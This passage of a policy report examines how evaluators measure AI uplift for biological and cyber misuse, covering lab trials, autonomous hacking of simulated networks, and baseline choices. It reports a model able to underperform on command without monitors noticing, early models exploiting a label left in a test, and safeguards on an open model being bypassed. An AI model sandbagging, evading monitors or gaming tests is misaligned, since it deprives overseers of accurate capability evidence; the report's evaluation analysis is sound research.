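Active Site's trial was fifteen times larger, but its main result was still inconclusive. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

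The results for individual tasks looked better for the models, with higher success rates in four of the five. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of people succeeded with models and 55% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who gave up, and having a model may affect who gives up. People with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

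Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because people had to complete each step of a task before reaching the next, so an early lead shows up again at each later step. It still suggests that the models helped people start and make progress, even if they rarely helped them finish.

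### Why nine completions settle so little

Active Site had expected many more people to finish. It chose its sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given it a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Outside forecasters also expected too much. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute before the results were known, and reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

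| Completing the core sequence | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

When only five people in a group succeed, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* puts it. Two more successes among the people with models would have put their group ahead, at 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a model that cuts completions by three-quarters about as well as one that multiplies them by two and a half.

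The trial also had low statistical power. If the models had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By the usual formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power would take roughly 350 to 400 people in each group, about five times as many as Active Site had. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no uplift.

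The result is evidence against a very large effect. If the true success rate with models had been the 27% that forecasters expected, a total as low as four out of 77 would have been almost impossible. But the trial can't distinguish a useless model from one that doubles a novice's small chance of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences in people's ability and the tasks' difficulty. They estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The trial is best read as showing a modest benefit, but that is far from certain.

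### Bad advice from the models

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that chatbots' inability to teach manual skills only partly explained the null result. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a DNA-assembly task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

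Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their final attempt and found that only 29 had a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29 but only 21% of the 56. The original count therefore made it look as if most people had known what to do and then failed to carry it out in the lab.

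If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. But the models' mistakes clearly hindered some people. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often recommended the wrong materials. This was the only task in which the internet-only group did better, by 18% to 16%, and anyone who failed it could not complete the core sequence.

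Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. A new trial wouldn't necessarily find a large uplift, though, because fixing a bad choice of materials won't improve anyone's technique.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biosecurity researchers have long argued about hands-on skill, which they call tacit knowledge. The term covers both a technician's practised movements and an expert's hunch about why an experiment has gone wrong. If acquiring it is the hardest step in making a biological weapon, a model that supplies facts and plans will help a novice very little.

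Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes this case from the everyday difficulty of laboratory work, where almost every step involves handling liquids and people learn by watching each other. If carrying out such procedures is the hard part, AI helps less, at least for now. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a weapons programme has to integrate many stages of work and build an organisation that can sustain them. On this view, risk assessments give too much weight to explicit knowledge, the kind a chatbot can write down, and policy should focus on stopping people from acquiring expertise and putting the stages together.

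Opponents consider this false reassurance. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can overcome the barrier, but not how many others would fail. Brent and McKelvey also cite earlier efforts to write down laboratory procedures, which could turn some supposedly tacit knowledge into instructions.

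Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also writing for SecureBio, think the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that have little in common. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological sciences in 2022, and that even schoolchildren learn many basic techniques. Most of those students had a teacher, and a lone attacker might not have one. But Jia and colleagues' main claim is that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. If they are right, the years it takes to become an expert offer little protection. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because publishing a detailed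 argument about the simplest route would be dangerous.

Active Site's trial offers evidence for both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be much harder, because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core sequence, even though Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both and then combine tasks that the trial kept separate.

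Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Some tacit knowledge may therefore be easier to pick up by watching than by reading, and models that can demonstrate a task might provide more uplift than models that only describe it. Automation could also remove some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments, so the person making the request needs less practical skill. People still built the laboratory, stocked it and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and Turner stresses that the laboratory does not show that novices can do dangerous work.

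Both sides of the dispute accept that some laboratory skills take years to learn. They disagree about whether an attacker needs those skills, which the trials so far have not tested.

### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

Even with a precise measure of uplift, a government would still have to estimate how many more outbreaks to expect. Parry and colleagues put a version of this question to their forecasters, who were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasters estimated the probability that an attack or a laboratory accident would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median answer was 0.3%. After learning Active Site's results, 65 of them answered again and the median fell to 0.2%.

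The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models and different results. If 25% of the people with models completed the core sequence, compared with 5% of those without, this fivefold uplift would roughly double the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

The second figure should be smaller for two reasons. The outbreak risk includes accidents by trained scientists, which don't depend on what novices can do. An attacker also has to want to cause an epidemic, obtain the materials and succeed at everything the trial left out. The forecasters' answers fit this explanation fairly well. With 50% of people succeeding, their median forecast rose to 1.3%, so each ten percentage points of laboratory success added about 0.2 points of outbreak risk. Extending that line to zero success would leave a risk of about 0.2%, which would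 come from sources other than newly capable novices.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the people making them had just misjudged the trial's results. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% for the control group and 40% for the group with models, while the superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The forecasters also disagreed about the initial outbreak risk. A quarter put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least a two hundredfold difference. The survey is most useful as a warning against assuming that a model which multiplies the success rate in a trial multiplies the danger by the same amount.

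### Keeping up with new models

The models in Active Site's trial were out of date by the time its results appeared. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models and helped with the trial, counts four leading models released while the trial was running. Companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial, let alone the preparation. METR proposes a separate programme of large trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model are still reliable.

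This would mean releasing some models before anyone had measured their uplift properly. METR accepts this risk for models on a company's own servers, where the company can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. This approach does not work for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights, or where the danger in the meantime would be too great.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to these trials than finding people to organise them. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology test questions. Adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants and laboratory are in place. But a team of four needed more than a year to set up and run the trial, including getting ethical approval, recruiting participants and designing the tasks.

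METR also warns that a trial may underestimate what people could eventually do with the same model. For example, two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have used one to help diagnose a problem. But heavier use of the models did not predict success in the cell task, so it is not clear that using them more would have helped. Researchers could find out by training participants better and giving them more time.

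Trials of experts will be harder still, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to discover something new rather than follow an established procedure. Yet some researchers consider experts the more dangerous users. Anthropic's trials include them, but only for planning. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices or experts with a 2026 model. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat of Active Site's trial, but they made that prediction before SecureBio and RAND published their reanalysis.

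METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids part of the problem by comparing two models, with no group working without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI-training software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design suits work that few people now do without AI, and researchers can repeat it whenever a new model comes out. But it measures only the gain from one model to the next, so it would not detect even a large uplift from Opus 4.6 over the internet alone.

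## Tests of how much of a task the model completes by itself

A human trial is useful while people still do a meaningful share of the work. Once a model can carry out a whole task from a short instruction, it hardly matters who types the instruction, so a trial with 80 novices would mostly measure the same model 80 times. Evaluators therefore also give tasks to the model alone and record how far it gets. The result is a rough minimum for p₁, a person's chance of success with the model, because even a beginner can let the model do the task. To calculate uplift, evaluators must still estimate p₀, the chance of success at the baseline.

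These tests are most advanced in cybersecurity. In biology, they cover only the parts of the work that a computer can do or simulate.

### Steps finished and tasks completed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

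The gap between the two models looks modest if testers count steps and large if they count finished attacks. The three complete runs account for much of the difference in steps. Without them, Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6.

Counting steps gives earlier warning, since a model can improve a lot while its completion rate stays at zero. But it weights every step equally, and an attack that stops at step 22 may achieve nothing. How much partial progress matters depends on the user. An expert might be able to finish the last ten steps, whereas a novice would be stuck.

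OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw and pools them over five attempts, so a score can combine milestones that the model never reached together in one attempt. ExploitGym gives credit only if the attack fully works and uses the intended flaw, although a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

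Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Astra completed nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, because an attack with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The average is more relevant if one failure would alert the target's security team.

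A success rate also leaves out how much help the model needed and how much time and money the attempt took. Testers can count human interventions, which indicate how much skill the user must still supply. They can record the time and money spent, which affect how many people could carry out an attack and how often. They can also rank tasks by how long a human expert would need and find the longest ones that a model completes reliably. In February 2026, AISI used this approach to estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models then improved faster than projected.

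### Simulated company networks

AISI first tested models on adapted versions of public hacking puzzles. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely represented the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore began building whole networks.

Other models soon followed Mythos Preview in completing The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance.

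Unlike The Last Ones, AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no weakness that its designers planted for models to find. It represents a company doing sensitive research, and its defences follow many standard security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

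| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building the range's network, and some news coverage compared the model's five hours with that figure, which doesn't measure the time needed to break in.

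AISI was particularly struck that the models succeeded by forming and testing theories about the network and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions of the test limit what it implies about real attacks. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that ordinary customers face. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them. A real team might have noticed the attack during a median run of 15 hours. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively began with a foothold in the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately in the next version.

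The simulated network was also smaller than most real company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search through.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests that it would succeed at least 74% of the time on this network, at 95% confidence. This is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs had the same target. Even so, a user in the same conditions would only have to choose a goal and pay about $168. On a real target, the user would also need a foothold, a way past the model's safeguards and some luck with the defenders.

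### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI rates its models against thresholds in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach this level. By the model's release in September, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, which requires safeguards even when OpenAI's own staff use the model.

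The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws in a web browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra produced a working attack on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

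The browser test shows why testers should report human interventions in detail. Nobody told Astra how to break in, but people noticed that its first success was incomplete. A user without the expertise to notice this might have stopped too early.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, so the labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for a model. Astra solved none of the seven challenges at the highest level, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

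OpenAI's case under the condition about many critical systems therefore depends heavily on its own browser and operating-system tests, which covered few targets. The condition about planning and carrying out a new attack has had stronger support since AISI's December results, which AISI says back the Critical rating for both Astra models. The accidental head start weakens that support somewhat, as does Astra's 52% average in Irregular's short tests of evading detection, compared with 100% in Irregular's tests of exploiting flaws and of simulated network attacks. Zero Energy had no human defenders to evade, so Astra's perfect score in AISI's test may overstate how often it would succeed against a company that is watching for attacks.

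### Biology in simulation

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the nearest biological equivalent of Zero Energy, a test in a simulated laboratory. Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, with no human guidance once the run had started.

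OpenAI calls the test exploratory and has not decided what result would indicate a worrying level of uplift. Turner quotes no score. Even a perfect score would be hard to apply to a lone attacker, because the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. The simulated experiments could also fail only in ways the designers had included.

In a real laboratory, even a highly automated one, someone has to obtain materials, install and stock the equipment, move samples between unconnected machines and repair whatever breaks.

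OpenAI's Critical biological level concerns experts trying to create a new pathogen, whereas the level below it, High, concerns novices working with a known one. In the main tests for Critical, a model predicts the results of harmless experiments, mostly unpublished, rather than completing a task. The theory is that better predictions would save an expert trial and error. GPT-6 Astra fell short of all four thresholds. The table gives the better score where OpenAI also tested a version without refusals.

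| What the model predicts | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether modified gene-therapy viruses will assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which animals' cells some bat viruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus of bacteria and its host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

Two of the three comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol show almost no progress, although the same two models differed greatly in cybersecurity. But the thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts and expects to revise the thresholds and the methods.

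Models do much better on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task where a model must rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers about them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the original tools' performance. It also scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, compared with 22% for experts. Even so, SecureBio found that changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct jump in biological ability.

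OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with new biological threats. They judged it weak at combining known concepts into original ideas. The scientists used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, so the result is reassuring about beginners. It is less informative about the experts whom the Critical level is meant to cover, because they could guide the model much more closely.

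### What distorts the scores

A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and computing budget testers give it. If these are inadequate, the model will seem less capable than it is. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompts, and describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A regulator should therefore treat a failed test as weaker evidence than a passed one, especially if the testers set a tight budget. For its February estimate of how fast cyber ability was growing, for example, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write).

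Refusals can also make a model look less capable. On OpenAI's questions about faulty laboratory procedures, GPT-6 Astra scored 48% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 63% after OpenAI adjusted for them. Both scores were above 36%, the mark for a strong expert's performance.

Other flaws in tests push scores up. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that its training data included some of the historical vulnerabilities. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given and used a different one it recalled instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, so memory cannot explain all of its ability.

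Models can also pick up clues from the test itself. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to say which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some early versions of Astra worked this out from a label the testers had left in the software. OpenAI has retired the test.

A model that recognises a test could also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra has ever underperformed without being told to.

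A test also stops distinguishing between models once they all reach the top score. OpenAI has retired two older cyber tests for this reason, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99% of a newer set of software-analysis problems within four attempts. Time and cost can still show progress after that point. Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt at the Zero Energy range, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost less than half as much. AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

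## Compared with what: the choice of baseline

Calculating uplift from a trial result or a test score requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than anything about the model. Active Site used the internet without AI as its baseline, while METR's pilot used an older Claude model.

Three baselines are common in AI policy. A pre-AI baseline is what people could do before capable AI models existed, for example with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline is everything available today, including the most helpful models already released. A competitor baseline is one named rival's model. In an invented example, a person has a 12% chance of completing a task with a new model:

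| Baseline | Chance at baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI | 2% | 10 points | 6 |
| A named competitor's model | 8% | 4 points | 1.5 |
| Everything available today | 10% | 2 points | 1.2 |

A law covering any model that doubles the chance of success would apply to this model under the pre-AI baseline but not under the other two. Some AI statutes partly settle the choice of baseline by excluding help that consists of public information.

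"Available" also needs a definition. If a rival's safeguards reliably stop misuse, even a highly capable model from that rival gives an attacker little help. All of an open-weight model's capabilities count as available, because users can remove its safeguards.

### Ten small steps

Suppose regulators compare each new model with its predecessor and act only if it doubles a person's chance of success. Ten models come out in turn, and each raises that chance to 1.2 times what it was with the model before. Regulators never act, but the chance is now about 6.2 times its original level, so a person who started with a 2% chance has a chance of about 12.4%. If regulators had compared each model with the original starting point, they would have acted on the fourth, which raised the chance to 2.07 times its original level.

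The ratio stays at 1.2 throughout, but the steps grow in percentage points. The first model adds 0.4 points and the tenth adds 2.1, which is more than the person's entire chance at the start. (The pattern can't continue forever, because no chance exceeds 100%. It best fits novices attempting something very hard.)

A developer could also stay below the threshold by releasing models more often. Two releases that each multiply the chance by 1.5 would both pass, but a single release with the same total effect, 2.25, would not. Risk accumulates faster with several developers. If five companies each release one model a year, and every release raises the total risk by a tenth, the risk grows by about 60% a year.

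*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) warns that each model can look safe when judged by the risk it adds, while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

### The case for measuring against today's world

An official deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know what the restriction would change. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, restricting one supplier burdens its lawful users but barely reduces the danger. Export officials face the same argument when foreign companies sell the goods that the officials want to control.

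In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the debate its main framework for marginal risk. They objected that some researchers had shown a model giving out dangerous information without checking whether the same information was already online. Their framework has six steps: describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences; look for evidence of added risk; consider how easily society could defend against it; and state the uncertainties. They judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard.

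The method doesn't always favour developers. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from open models that search software for flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for that. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular victim with much less skill than Photoshop required. They also acknowledged that their framework cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

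Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI "relative to existing computer systems". He pointed out that many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, but that far more powerful models had since had little effect on security threats. The firm still takes this position in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, which calls for any new laws to define marginal risks clearly.

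However, Casado uses the term differently from Kapoor and colleagues, to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. A large increase in an old risk, such as hacking, might not qualify. It is also unclear whether "existing computer systems" include the AI models already on the market. If they don't, Casado's baseline is close to a pre-AI one, and many current models would show a large uplift against it.

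*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to help people identify and study the risks.

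This answers Casado on duties to test and disclose, which cost relatively little and produce the missing evidence. It is a weaker answer on duties to restrict a model, where a mistake has worse consequences. Casado's complaint that the debate rested on hypotheticals is also much weaker now in cybersecurity, because AISI has recorded models taking over simulated company networks. The complaint still has some merit in biology, where the largest trial was inconclusive.

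### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some companies have reserved the right to weaken their own safeguards if a rival's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 13 safety frameworks that AI organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

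Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 with stricter conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that a rival was in this position, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said it might relax its security against model theft if public models with weaker security were about as capable.

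These clauses have a reasonable motive, since safeguards cost money and inconvenience customers. But a company can rarely inspect a rival's safeguards, and has a commercial interest in judging them weak. Williams and colleagues add that, even with perfect information, total misuse risk stays the same only under certain conditions:

- Attackers know about the riskier model. Some may know only the famous one.
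- They can switch to it easily. Running an open-weight model, for instance, can take more computing power and skill than using a chatbot.
- They gain nothing by using both models. In practice, the two may have complementary strengths.

Accidents are different again, because they increase with the number of users. If a second company's chatbot starts giving dangerous health advice, more people receive such advice, even if the first company's chatbot is just as bad.

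The comparison also lets the least careful company set the standard for the others. European transport regulation also compares risks, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Regulators would not loosen an airline's safety rules because a competitor had more fatal crashes.

A baseline that includes other available models also creates a logical problem. Suppose two companies release equally helpful models without safeguards, and each model raises a person's chance of success from 2% to 12%. If the baseline for each model includes the other, each has an uplift of zero. Both companies could then claim that their models are neutral tools, and nobody would be responsible for the ten-percentage-point increase. Meta's 2025 framework came close to this position, because a model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without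 this particular model". Neither of two identical models could meet that test.

Courts have faced similar cases. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the worker's disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems would hold all five liable. A company that recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and then weakened them would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

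Defenders of the post-AI baseline can reply that this is a reason to regulate all the suppliers together, and that restricting just one would still achieve little. That is true if the others stay on the market. But then a low uplift against today's world is relevant to the order in which to act, and does not show that the model is harmless.

### Open weights move the baseline for good

The help that attackers get from hosted models can fall as well as rise, but published weights stay in circulation. Any help those weights give is therefore part of every later baseline that includes existing AI, which reduces the measured uplift of every later model.

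Developers of open models use the same baseline in their own decisions. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other open and closed models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The comparison with open models matters more for misuse, because even when a more capable closed model has working safeguards, attackers still gain from a weaker model that has none.

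A closed model therefore shows a large uplift against today's world for as long as it keeps its lead. In cybersecurity, that lead has recently been around half a year. The table combines figures from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

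| Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks | About 5 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models. It now thinks the gap has broadly held since July 2026, while open models have become more capable. The lag is shorter on general tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in early December.

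A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with the leading American models. (CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre.) Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the leaders. Given 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the leaders managed it for 20 on average. There is also a large gap between today's top models. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy, which AISI had called its hardest a week earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore seems to provide a large uplift in hacking even against a post-AI baseline. If open models stay as far behind as they are now, most of that uplift could disappear during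 2027 without any change to GPT-6.2 Astra itself.

The evidence on biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models in both biology and hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks. These results do not show how much an open model would help a novice in a laboratory.

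Even a temporary lead has value, which weakens the claim that restricting one supplier is pointless. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, offered strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

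*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped write, ties precautions to how an open model compares with the closed frontier. It proposes the most intensive testing for open models that exceed that frontier, standard testing for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. Because the frontier keeps moving, a model that would have needed the heaviest precautions in spring could qualify for light ones by winter, though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The framework partly allows for this by keeping some absolute limits, setting stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and advising developers to review how small increases add up across releases.

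### A fixed year or two figures

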